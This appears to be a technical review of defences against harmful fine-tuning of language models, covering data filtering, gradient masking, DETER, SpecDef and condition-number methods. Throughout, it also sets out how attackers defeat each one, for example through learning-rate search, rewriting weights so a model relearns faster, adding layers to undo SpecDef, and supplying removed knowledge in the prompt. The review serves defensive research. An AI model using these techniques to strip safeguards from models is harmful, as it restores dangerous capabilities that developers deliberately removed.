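According to a 2026 review by Casper and colleagues, papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of examples of harmful fine-tuning. In tests by other researchers, however, the best defences have lasted several hundred steps, and many ordinary safeguards have failed within dozens. Defences that last longer tend to make the model lose much of its general knowledge and fluency, as TAR does.

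Hossain and colleagues cite this comparison as thousands of steps against hundreds, but the review itself gives one side in examples and the other in steps. A training step usually processes many examples at once. At 32 examples per step, 10,000 examples take only 313 steps, so a claim about 10,000 examples and an outside result of 300 steps could describe the same durability. TAR is easier to compare because both figures are in steps. Its first version claimed up to 5,000 steps, and the attack by Rosati and colleagues needed about 66.

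Even having to run several thousand fine-tuning steps might not deter attackers. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. If computing is that cheap, the main expense may be finding or writing the harmful training data, and Casper and colleagues are unsure whether that is much of an obstacle.

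## Does keeping knowledge out during pretraining last longer?

Keeping knowledge out during pretraining has lasted longer in most comparisons so far. A model that was not trained on a subject in pretraining takes longer to fine-tune on it than a model that learned the subject and was then treated to remove it. How much longer depends heavily on the test. Estimates of the fine-tuning needed to undo ordinary filtering range from 100,000 to about 300 million tokens. The computing costs little either way, at less than $100 for the two attacks that researchers have priced.

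### Why not teach it at all?

TAR and similar treatments try to remove knowledge a model already has. Casper and colleagues point out that models pick up most of their core knowledge in pretraining, so a developer can try to keep the unwanted knowledge out then. An attacker would have to teach the model the subject rather than just revive what it once knew.

Filtering pretraining data combines the two kinds of protection, because the company selects data to shape the weights that attackers will later start from. The company doesn't need to perturb any data, because the model can't learn from documents that aren't in the training set. But it is difficult to find the right documents to remove among hundreds of millions.

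The company also has to choose the restricted subject before pretraining starts. Casper and colleagues note that it may not discover a bad filter until the end of a long run, and may then have to train again from scratch.

### Filtering documents

In the largest of these experiments, *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They tried to keep the kind of biology that the WMDP biosecurity questions cover out of the training data.

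Their filter has two stages. The first checks each document for words from a list that a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. More than 90% of training documents contain too few of these words to be flagged and are kept without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier scores the remaining documents and discards those too close to the subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computation used to train the model. For the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and discarded every document the word list flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of pretraining.

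A model can do well on WMDP without knowing much, since always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the biology questions right. O'Brien and colleagues therefore used 868 questions that other models couldn't guess from the answer options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance in that format. The team saw no drop in general knowledge.

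They then fine-tuned the models on the 24,453 documents themselves, going through them twice. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best post-training treatments the team tried. Those treatments were versions of circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful text. The test ended at 10,000 steps, so that figure is not a measured breaking point.

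Fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopedia articles is a better test of whether the knowledge was really absent. It quickly undid circuit-breaking, much as Qi and colleagues had undone RepNoise and TAR with unrelated data. The filtered models still lacked the knowledge after the same fine-tuning.

The team also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping this would make the models harder to teach than filtering out the real information would. They found no convincing benefit over filtering alone, and training on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores.

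### Filtering tokens

Discarding whole documents is a crude way to filter training data. If a long article on farming contains one paragraph about a disease, the filter must either remove the whole article or keep the paragraph. Even short passages can teach a model, as when GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from fragments in otherwise English documents.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore remove individual tokens. They tried to keep out medicine while preserving biology, because their models were too small to show any real dangerous ability. The method has three steps:

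1. Label a sample of text. A tool for interpreting an existing language model picks out internal features that respond to medical content. A token counts as medical if it strongly activates at least two of them, and the label then spreads to neighbouring tokens that activate at least one, so that it covers "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter".
2. Train a small classifier on those labels and run it over the whole pretraining set. It reads the text in both directions, since "virus" could refer to a disease or a computer program.
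3. Pretrain without learning from the medical tokens. In the milder version, called loss masking, the model still reads them but never trains to predict them. In the stronger version, a placeholder replaces them.

To measure the effect, Rathi and Radford ask how little computation an ordinary model would need to be equally bad at medical text:

$$\text{slowdown}=\frac{C}{C'}\quad\text{where}\quad L_{unfiltered}(C')=L_{filtered}(C)$$

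C is the compute used to pretrain the filtered model, L is its loss on medical text, and C′ is the compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss. For the largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold with the placeholder and around 30-fold with document filtering. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

Rathi and Radford give each model training data in proportion to its size, so computation grows with the square of the number of parameters. A 7,000-fold slowdown then corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with roughly 21 million parameters, and a 30-fold slowdown to one with about 330 million. The smallest model in their main series has 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure seems to depend on extending the curve beyond the models they trained, though the gap between the two methods is large in any case.

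An attacker fine-tunes the existing model rather than repeating the pretraining, so this slowdown doesn't measure how much training the attack takes. When Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical articles, the placeholder version needed about nine times as many tokens as the document-filtered one to catch up with an unfiltered model, and the loss-masked version needed about twice as many. The placeholder version's advantage over document filtering thus fell from more than 200-fold before the attack to about ninefold during it.

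The filtered models scored at about chance on medical exam questions. In free-form answers they misused medical words, writing for example that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

Such a model can still learn to refuse questions about the subject it wasn't taught. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer everything else. The placeholder version refused health questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no notable rise in other refusals. Rathi and Radford suggest that it only had to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

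### Selective gradient masking

Both kinds of filter depend on good labels. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier in *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are relevant. A higher threshold for flagging documents would discard less harmless text but miss more relevant documents. Shilov and colleagues developed selective gradient masking to handle the documents that a filter misses.

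Instead of discarding text on the restricted subject, the developer lets the model learn it in a place that is easy to cut out. In their main experiment, a 254-million-parameter model learned from English Wikipedia, with biology as the restricted subject. In every block of the network, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units for biology. The treatment of each article depends on its label:

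| Article | While the model reads | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | All weights are active | Only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as something else | Reserved weights are off | Only the others |
| No firm label | All weights are active | All of them |

After pretraining, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero and the biology goes with them.

The method differs most from a filter in the last row of the table. If an article on farming contains a lot of biology but has no firm label, most of the learning from its biology passages still tends to go to the reserved weights, because they already handle biology from the labelled articles. In a smaller experiment with stories in English and Spanish, Shilov and colleagues measured how much learning from unlabelled text ends up in the other weights. They left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they removed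 the reserved weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. Less Spanish leaked into the other weights in larger models, though the largest in this test had only 64 million parameters.

On Wikipedia, the method removed more biology knowledge than filtering did at the same level of general knowledge, but needed about 5% more computation to reach that level. It didn't clearly make relearning harder than filtering did. An attacker needed 92 million biology tokens to restore biology knowledge to the level of an unfiltered model, the same number as with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. With a filter for biology alone, the attacker needed 85 million. With RMU, a post-training method that pushes the model's internal activity on the subject towards a random vector, the attacker needed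 only 13 million.

A developer might still prefer masking because one training run yields both a full model for people the developer trusts and a reduced model for everyone else. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extends this to several subjects, each with its own small removable module. The protection lasts only if nobody leaks the full model.

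### DETER

Filtering and masking keep the model from learning a subject during pretraining, but neither has a mechanism to slow its learning of that subject later. DETER (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) uses the documents that filtering discards to push the model away from the subject while it is still learning everything else.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also use medicine as the restricted subject. They rank documents by medical content and remove the top ones until a fifth of all tokens are gone. The most medical of these, amounting to 5% of the original tokens, become material for suppression. Leaving out the details of the optimiser, training then alternates between two kinds of step:

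$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L_{general}(\theta)\qquad\text{and, once every 50 steps,}\qquad\theta\leftarrow\theta+c\,\eta\,\nabla L_{medical}(\theta)$$

The first is ordinary pretraining on the filtered data. The second moves the weights in the direction that raises the loss on medical text, and c sets the size of that move. The extra steps add about 2% to the computation.

Suppressing medical knowledge throughout pretraining worked much better than suppressing it afterward. When Glarou and Jaggi raised the medical loss of a filtered model with 521 million parameters only after pretraining, an attacker needed just 1.06 times as many tokens as with filtering alone. With suppression throughout pretraining, the attacker needed 13.5 times as many. The table shows how many million tokens of medical articles from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, each model needed to predict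 such articles as well as an unfiltered model does.

| Parameters | Document filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | DETER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

DETER's lead over filtering grows from threefold to twentyfold as model size increases. This is encouraging for even larger models, but four sizes of one kind of model are too few to establish a trend.

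The method depends on how the optimiser keeps its running averages of past gradients. Glarou and Jaggi keep separate averages for the two kinds of step. When the two kinds shared averages in the smallest model, the loss on medical text before any attack rose by 10.99 instead of 0.47, so the suppression looked far stronger. But nearly all of that extra loss disappeared within the first few fine-tuning steps, and the attacker needed slightly fewer tokens than with separate averages. TAR's inventors had encountered a similar problem.

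Undoing either protection still takes very little training in absolute terms. Glarou and Jaggi pretrain on about 20 tokens per parameter, so they trained their largest model on roughly 20.6 billion tokens. The 2.09 million tokens needed to undo DETER are 0.01% of that, and the 0.10 million needed to undo filtering are 0.0005%. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, undoing DETER takes a modern training chip less than a minute and costs about four cents. Such a low cost for a small model doesn't rule out the protection being useful if the cost keeps growing with model size, but nobody has tested whether it does.

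### Why the figures for filtering differ so much

O'Brien and colleagues report that filtering resisted 305 million tokens of fine-tuning. Glarou and Jaggi needed only 0.10 million tokens to undo filtering, about 3,000 times fewer. Shilov and colleagues' result falls between these two.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Shilov and colleagues | Glarou and Jaggi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 254 million | 1.03 billion |
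| Pretraining tokens | 550 billion | 3.7 billion | 20.6 billion |
| Restricted subject | Biosecurity-related biology | All biology | Medicine |
| Attacker trains on | Documents on the subject | Wikipedia, half of it biology | PubMed articles |
| End point | Accuracy on WMDP questions | Loss on Wikipedia biology | Loss on PubMed articles |
| Tokens | Up to 305 million | 85–92 million | 0.10 million |
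| Share of pretraining | 0.06% | 2.3–2.5% | 0.0005% |

The end point is probably the largest part of the explanation. A model can get better at predicting medical articles just by picking up their vocabulary and layout, but answering a question requires knowing the fact itself. Glarou and Jaggi's data show this difference. After an attack using 0.10 million tokens, their filtered 521-million-parameter model had caught up with the unfiltered one on PubMed text but was no better at medical questions than before. Its loss on the right answers was 1.54 above the unfiltered model's, compared with 1.37 above at the start.

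That can't be the whole explanation, because Shilov and colleagues also measured loss on text, and their attacker still needed about 90 million tokens to match the unfiltered model. The unfiltered model's training data probably matters too. In their experiments, that model had trained on Wikipedia's biology articles, and the attacker had to match it on more articles of the same kind. The unfiltered model in the DETER experiments had trained on educational web pages, so it too had seen fairly little text like PubMed articles. An attacker who trains on PubMed gains an advantage that this model never had and soon catches up.

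The attacks also differed. Glarou and Jaggi tried many learning rates for each model and kept the fastest, while O'Brien and colleagues averaged four runs at a single rate and stopped after a fixed number of steps. Searching over learning rates can make a protection much less effective, as it did with TAR.

The role of model size is less clear. Filtering alone became slightly easier to undo as Glarou and Jaggi's models grew, so size by itself doesn't explain the gap. But a 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 550 billion tokens contains far more knowledge than any of the smaller models, so an attacker has to teach it more to match the same model trained on unfiltered data.

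None of these figures measures how much training it takes to undo filtering in general. Comparisons within a single study are more trustworthy because the attack and end point are the same for every method, and in all of these comparisons filtering outlasted the post-training treatments applied to ordinary models.

### Tests by other researchers

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate from the reported running time that one fine-tuning run in the *Deep Ignorance* attack took about ten hours on a single high-end chip and cost about $50. They treat the lost ability as restored at the end of the run, and conclude that undoing the filter costs less than $100 for someone who already has suitable data.

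O'Brien and colleagues expect data to be a bigger obstacle for an attacker than computing power. The WMDP datasets and questions, a deliberately harmless stand-in for dangerous material, cost more than $200,000 to make. Collecting the dangerous material itself might take more money and rarer expertise. Nobody has measured how much of it an attacker would need.

In some fields, the data withheld from pretraining is already public. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids much as other language models learn from text, and some developers have left viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues trained five sizes of one such model, with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at several tasks involving viral proteins, especially the larger models, and barely affected other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored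 nearly all of the lost performance. For the 3-billion-parameter model, this cost between $47 and $79 in computing, less than half a percent of what pretraining had cost.

Larger models needed more fine-tuning to recover the filtered knowledge. They learned more from each fine-tuning step, but they had more to learn. Rathi and Radford had found the opposite trend in ordinary language models, where larger models needed fewer tokens relative to their pretraining. It is therefore still unclear whether filtering becomes a stronger barrier in very large models.

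*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) raised a more basic objection fourteen months after *Deep Ignorance*. The researchers took the published filtered and unfiltered models and rewrote some of their weights, using a quick method that needs no data. This leaves every answer unchanged but alters how the model responds to training. They then fine-tuned each model on WMDP biology questions for 293 steps and tested it on those questions and on others it hadn't seen.

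| Model | Questions in the training data | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

A rewritten unfiltered model can therefore look more resistant than a filtered one, even though it was pretrained on the data that filtering removes. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own.

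The table supports a weaker version of that claim. On new questions, which measure knowledge better than questions the model has trained on, the faster filtered model still trails the unfiltered one by six points. The gap is small given the variation across three runs, but it suggests that some knowledge is missing. The attack also uses the simplest form of training, and its effect may differ with the optimisers that attackers normally choose. Still, it removes much of the filtered model's lead with almost no effort, and *Deep Ignorance* didn't test for it.

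### Knowledge supplied in the prompt

A model pretrained on filtered data can still use the missing knowledge if the user supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when given the abstract. Adding circuit-breaking stopped them from using it, but every combination of defences failed when the attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract.

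A search tool can supply such text automatically. O'Brien and colleagues reply that an attacker with a search tool could read the results directly, so the model adds little. This argument is more convincing for a simple fact than for a plan that draws on 50 papers, where much of the model's help is in combining the information. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences available but advise developers not to rely on it alone, partly because of this weakness. Shilov and colleagues expect their method to share it.

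For a closed model, the weakness can be an advantage, because the company could connect a filtered model to a database of sensitive biology only for researchers it trusts.

### Behaviours and neighbouring subjects

Filtering works less well against behaviour than against knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text, and these didn't consistently resist fine-tuning any better than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that exact scientific facts come from a small number of documents, whereas a model can be rude or obey a harmful request without any precise knowledge. Style may be similar. Since 20 pictures are enough to teach a generator the illustrator's style, leaving her work out of pretraining would probably make the style only slightly harder to copy.

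Casper and colleagues say that filtering has also done poorly for some narrow scientific topics, and that one implementation was ineffective in gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model. They attribute the gpt-oss finding to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* by Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), who fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity before its release. The result suggests that details of the filter matter, but developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how, so outsiders can't tell what went wrong. The biology attack also trained the model to browse the web, which is a hard test for any filter because the model can look up information it wasn't trained on.

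Subjects overlap, so removing one damages a model's knowledge of related ones. Glarou and Jaggi measured this using the probability a model gives each token of a correct answer. Compared with an unfiltered model, their largest DETER model gave typical tokens about one sixtieth of the probability on medical questions and a little over half on biology questions. Token filtering was less selective at that size, leaving about a twentieth on medicine and just over a third on biology. A company that blocks pathogen expertise would also damage the model's knowledge of vaccine research, and vaccine scientists are among the people most likely to want the model.

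It is unclear how far these results carry over to current models. Medicine and Wikipedia biology stand in for dangerous knowledge, and most of the models have fewer than 2 billion parameters. O'Brien and colleagues trained theirs only until the unfiltered version got half the WMDP biology questions right. Rathi and Radford suggest that filtering may stop improving at some model size, because a sufficiently capable model could learn a subject from the few documents the filter misses or from a handful of examples in its prompt.

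## What can be proved about either kind of protection?

Nobody has proved that either kind of protection stops an attacker who is free to choose how to train. The proofs so far cover narrower cases, such as classifiers with randomly drawn weights, or attackers who use only one simple training method. The broadest result shows how an informed attacker can undo a whole class of defences that slow training down.

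### Why a bound has to leave something out

The illustrator would like a guarantee that no network trained on her pictures will get more than, say, 15% of clean pictures right. No such guarantee can hold for every possible setting of a network's weights. The possible settings of ResNet-18's weights, of which there are about 11 million, include those that training on clean pictures would produce, which score about 95%. Protecting the pictures can only make it unlikely that training ends at one of those settings, so any useful bound has to restrict the weights, the training method or the attacker's other data.

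Weights that perform well can also be very close to weights that perform badly. In *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 pictures with error-minimising noise, which left it at about 10% accuracy. They then fine-tuned it on 5% to 10% of the clean training set while forcing its weights to stay near their starting values, and accuracy rose to nearly 80%. In a similar test with 20% of the clean set, most of the recovery happened within a total distance of 1 in weight space, or a typical change of 0.0003 per weight.

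The clean pictures must have supplied some of that accuracy, so this result is better evidence of how near the good weights are than of what the network learned from the protected pictures. Still, an owner can't treat one network's failure as a sign that similar networks will fail.

### Certified learnability

Wang and colleagues responded with a bound that covers a whole neighbourhood of weights. The owner trains a surrogate on the protected pictures and makes 1,000 copies of it, adding random noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. She tests each copy on clean pictures, sorts the accuracies, and reads off the one at the quantile

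$$\bar q=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(q)+\frac{\eta}{\sigma}\Big)$$

Here q is the share of noisy classifiers that the bound must cover, and η is how far the centre of the noise may move away from the surrogate. Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations from the mean. Because the centre can move, the owner must read off a higher quantile than q, which would be enough if the centre were fixed.

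With q = 0.9, η = 1 and σ = 0.8, which are values from the paper, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28, adding 1/0.8 gives 2.53, and Φ(2.53) is 0.994. She therefore needs the 99.4th percentile of accuracy, which becomes the second-highest of her 1,000 samples after she adds a margin for the limited sample size. That accuracy is the certified (q, η)-learnability. Wherever the centre moves within distance η, at least 90% of the classifiers drawn around it score no higher.

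Wang and colleagues also designed noise to lower this bound, by optimising it against many randomly altered surrogates at once. They report 13.72% for CIFAR-10 at these settings, after subtracting 0.68 points to allow for surrogates with different starting accuracies. The bound itself is therefore 14.40%, which is still close to guessing.

The bound applies to weights drawn at random, which is not how an attacker gets them. Wang and colleagues argue that it still covers ordinary training, because when they trained ten networks on the same protected pictures, corresponding weights differed by only about 0.01, far less than the noise. But over 11 million weights, differences of 0.01 add up to a distance of about 33, whereas η is only 1. A trained network can also lie well within the range of the noise without being typical of the random draws. Noise of 0.8 on every weight is also very destructive.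 Wang and colleagues found that too much noise leaves few copies that beat the surrogate, so they train their surrogates to tolerate it. If most noisy copies would fail whatever the data, a low bound is little evidence that the protection works.

Tests outside the certified set support this. A network trained in the ordinary way on the new pictures recovered to 72.37% accuracy with a fifth of the clean data, compared with 78.55% for error-minimising noise. Adversarial training, a standard attack, reached 85.03% on the new pictures and 84.97% on clean ones, so the protection had no effect. One-pixel shortcut, an older method that marks each class by changing a single pixel, held the same adversarial training to 10.45%. The two methods' results under this attack therefore differed by about 75 points, although their certificates were almost identical when Wang and colleagues computed them in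 the same way (13.43% for theirs and 13.65% for one-pixel shortcut).

The bound may be more useful for comparing protections against small changes in the weights. Computing it takes only about one GPU-hour for CIFAR-10, although making the protected pictures took about 40. Extending it is harder because a larger η needs more noise, which makes the noisy copies worse and the bound less informative.

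### Making the classes overlap

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, try to avoid assumptions about the attacker's network by working on the data alone. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given population of examples:

$$\text{Bayes error}=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[1-\max_c\,p(y=c\mid x)\Big]$$

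If 70% of the pictures with a certain appearance show hens and 30% show ducks, the best guess is "hen", and it will be wrong 30% of the time no matter how much training the model gets.

The owner can't calculate the Bayes error exactly from a finite collection of pictures, so she estimates it. For each picture, she takes a vote among the labels of the other pictures, giving more weight to pictures that a ResNet-18 represents similarly. She then changes the pictures, within the usual limit of 8/255, to make these votes less decisive. On CIFAR-10 this raised the estimate from 5.65% to 24.53%.

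Zhang and colleagues prove that, with small enough steps, the estimate for the altered pictures is never lower than for the originals. This guarantee is much weaker than the title suggests, because it sets no minimum increase and concerns the published pictures, whereas the attacker wants to classify clean ones. Error can be high on the published pictures and still be low on clean ones. For example, if someone flips 30% of the labels at random in a collection of hens and ducks, no classifier can be expected to match more than 70% of the published labels, but a network that learns the majority label for each kind of picture will still get clean ones right. Conversely, error-minimising noise protects pictures while making their labels easier to predict.

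So the case for this method depends on its test results, which are mixed. A ResNet-18 trained only on protected pictures reached 28.12% accuracy. Adversarial training raised this to 74.5%. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is still more than 20 points below normal training on clean pictures. But adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean pictures too, to about 85% in the tests by Wang and colleagues, so the protection itself probably accounts for only about ten points of that gap.

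The method did better when half the training set was clean. Training on the clean half alone gave 91.16%, and adding the protected half lowered that to 69.68%. With error-minimising noise, adding the protected half raised it slightly, to 92.51%. An owner who controls only some of the data might therefore still do substantial damage to the attacker's model, at least until the attacker learns to recognise and exclude her pictures.

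### Curvature and the speed of training

Most of the theory about resistant models concerns how fast they can be fine-tuned. Training can be pictured as walking downhill on a landscape whose height is the loss. If the ground curves sharply in some direction, a long step overshoots the bottom and lands higher up on the other side, so the walker has to take short steps, even in directions where the slope is gentle.

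Suppose the loss has 100 times as much curvature in one direction as in another. With a step size that suits the sharper direction, each step removes 1% of the remaining distance in the gentler direction, so halving that distance takes about 69 steps. If the sharper direction's curvature increases by another factor of 100, halving the distance takes about 6,900 steps.

Rosati and colleagues, in the February 2026 paper that tested TAR at five learning rates, build on two standard results about this. Both use the smoothness constant L, which limits how fast the gradient can change as the weights move, and which is at least as large as the sharpest curvature. The first is for ordinary gradient descent on any smooth loss. The second is for Nesterov's accelerated method, which adds a kind of momentum, on a convex (bowl-shaped) loss:

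$$k\ \ge\ \frac{\big(L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|\big)^2}{\epsilon^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad k\ \ge\ \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0-\theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}}\;-\;1$$

Here k is the number of steps, θ₀ the published weights and θ_* the weights the attacker is heading for. In the first formula, ε is how small the gradient has to become. In the second, it is how close the loss has to get to its minimum. With a distance of 2 and ε = 0.1, the formulas give these step counts:

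| | L = 1 | L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 400 | 4,000,000 |
| Accelerated method | 8 | 89 |

Raising L 100-fold multiplies the first bound by 10,000 but the accelerated bound by only 10, apart from the −1 and rounding, so an attacker who picks a better training method avoids most of the slowdown.

However, both formulas give a number of steps that is enough, while a defender needs to know that fewer would not be. Nesterov's rate is the best possible for the hardest problems of its kind, but a particular fine-tuning task may be much easier. The 10,000 figure is also an overestimate if the defence leaves the model's starting loss unchanged. An earlier line of the same derivation gives 2L(starting loss − final loss)/ε² steps, which rises only 100-fold if both losses stay the same. The theory explains why sharper curvature should slow an attacker, but only experiments can measure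 by how much.

### SpecDef

To use this, a developer has to make the loss curve more sharply without changing what the model does. Rosati and colleagues prove a lower bound on the loss's maximum curvature. The bound rises with a weight matrix's largest singular value, which is the most the matrix can stretch any input. How far it rises depends on how well the matrix lines up with the other parts of the network. Their method, spectral deformation (SpecDef), makes some matrices stretch their inputs far more and adds layers that shrink the result back.

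The simplest example is a model with a single weight that computes 2x. The developer replaces the 2 with two weights, 2,000 and 0.001, whose product is still 2. Raising the original weight by 0.01 changes the output to 2.01x, but raising the second new weight by the same amount changes it to 22x. Training now needs tiny steps to avoid diverging, and those steps hardly move the first weight.

In the real method, the developer picks a few layers, computes each matrix's singular values, multiplies the largest ones by a factor α, and inserts a correcting layer. This took under 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. Scores on general tests changed by about one percentage point at most, even when α was a billion.

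Rosati and colleagues applied SpecDef to a version of Llama-3.1-8B from which another method had removed biosecurity knowledge. Without SpecDef, fine-tuning raised the model's score on the WMDP biosecurity questions above 60% in 20 to 120 steps, depending on the learning rate. With SpecDef at α = 10,000, every run at all five learning rates wrecked the model within about ten steps, and its scores stayed around 20%. Three optimisers that take account of curvature also failed to overcome SpecDef, although it needed a larger α to stop the best of them, Muon, every time.

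An α that is too small can help the attacker, because the stretched weights also produce larger gradients. In a test of harmful fine-tuning at the lowest learning rate, the untreated model took 293 steps to pass 60% harmfulness. With α = 1,000, the runs ended after about 33 steps with an average harmfulness of 67%, though at least one run had damaged the model.

SpecDef isn't selective. The sharp curvature comes from the weights, so it hinders any fine-tuning, the hospital's as well as the attacker's. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. SpecDef may also cause problems for people who only want to run the model. When Rosati and colleagues stored the weights at lower precision, which many people do to fit a model on a cheaper machine, the treated model became numerically unstable.

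### The limit theorem

The same trick works in reverse. If a developer has stretched a matrix by a factor of a million, an attacker can split it into three matrices that each stretch by 100, since 100 × 100 × 100 is a million. The outputs stay the same, but no single matrix is extreme.

Rosati and colleagues turn this into a limit on what such defences can achieve, in two parts. The first concerns feed-forward networks whose inputs are bounded and whose activation functions (the simple non-linear steps between layers) don't amplify differences much and have similarly limited derivatives. In these networks, the only way to raise curvature without any upper limit while preserving the outputs is to change the weight matrices. The second part gives the price of undoing it. If the network has n layers and its largest singular value is M, the attacker can reduce that value to

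$$M^{1/k}\quad\text{by adding at most}\quad (k-1)\,n\quad\text{linear layers}$$

The attacker's model grows in proportion to k, but k grows only with the logarithm of M, which weakens the developer's position. If training works normally once no singular value exceeds 100, the attacker needs k = 3 when M is a million and k = 6 when M is a trillion. Rosati and colleagues extend the result to common architectures, including transformers, under further technical assumptions.

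Strictly, the second part is about singular values, and the return of normal training speed is an experimental finding. With one treated layer in the Llama model, one added layer defeated α = 100,000, two defeated a million and three defeated a billion. Treating every layer made the attack harder, because the effects of moderate stretching in many layers multiply. For a small model with 360 million parameters, the attacker's version had to be about four, six and ten times as large for α of 100,000, a million and ten million, respectively. At ten million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. A decent graphics card could easily handle that, but tenfold growth would be a serious obstacle to attacking a very large model.

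The published form of SpecDef is easier to undo than this. The correcting layer is directly next to the layer it corrects, so an attacker who knows where the two layers are can multiply their matrices together and recover the original. Rosati and colleagues acknowledge this, but they didn't try to hide the correction because the general attack would also work on a better-hidden version.

They conclude that any method of slowing harmful training is open to this attack, but their theorem covers only defences that preserve the model's outputs and slow training by raising curvature without limit. In older defences, including TAR and RepNoise, they found singular values close to those of the untreated model, none above about 15, so the theorem doesn't explain why those defences failed in tests. It also doesn't directly cover the filtering of pretraining data or Apple's lock, which makes each training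 step take more computation instead of adding steps. The analysis leaves out attackers who distil the model or train a new one from scratch.

### Slowing one task only

Condition-number immunisation aims for the selectivity that SpecDef lacks. The condition number κ is the sharpest curvature divided by the gentlest. Zheng, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Model Immunization from a Condition Number Perspective*, start from a standard bound for gradient descent with a fixed step size on a strongly convex loss:

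$$\|w_t-w^*\|^2\ \le\ \Big(1-\frac{1}{\kappa}\Big)^t\,\|w_0-w^*\|^2$$

The weights after t steps are w_t, and w* is the best setting. The bound guarantees a hundredfold reduction in the squared distance between w_t and w* after 44 steps when κ is 10, and after about 4,600 steps when κ is 1,000.

The proofs assume that the model's feature extractor is linear and that the attacker freezes it, training only a linear layer on top with squared error. The curvature is then θᵀKθ, where θ is the extractor and K describes how much the data vary in each direction and how those variations are correlated. The developer can choose θ but not K. Because K differs between the harmful and the permitted data, one θ can make κ large for the harmful task and small for the permitted one.

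Suppose the data have two features. In the permitted data the two entries of K are 100 and 1, and in the harmful data they are 1 and 100, so κ is 100 for both tasks. The developer's extractor multiplies the second feature by 10, which multiplies its entry by 100:

| | Entries before | κ before | Entries after | κ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted task | 100 and 1 | 100 | 100 and 100 | 1 |
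| Harmful task | 1 and 100 | 100 | 1 and 10,000 | 10,000 |

The permitted task is now as easy as it can be, while the bound for the harmful one allows about 100 times as many steps as before. This works only because the two kinds of data vary in different directions. Zheng and colleagues point out that the two aims conflict when the directions line up. If the two K's were identical, κ would always be the same for both tasks. This is a worry for the company because texts on pathogens and texts on vaccines probably vary in much the same ways.

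Zheng and colleagues add two terms to the training objective, one to raise κ for the harmful task and one to lower it for the permitted task. They prove that each term moves its κ in the intended direction at every update if the steps are small enough and the largest and smallest singular values are unique. They also report that the method works on deep image networks, a ResNet and a vision transformer, but the proofs don't cover them.

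Even in the linear case, the guarantee depends on the attacker using plain gradient descent. The model can still learn the harmful task, and an attacker who noticed the features' unequal scales could divide the second feature by 10 to undo the protection. With a linear layer and squared error, the attacker could also skip gradient descent and calculate the best weights directly.

### What each guarantee covers

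| Result | Models | Data | Training method | Attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified learnability | At least 90% of classifiers drawn at random near a surrogate | One protected dataset and one clean test set | Any, if it yields weights like those draws | May know anything, but can't choose the weights freely |
| Bayes error | None, apart from the network used for the estimate | The published pictures, not clean ones | None | Not considered |
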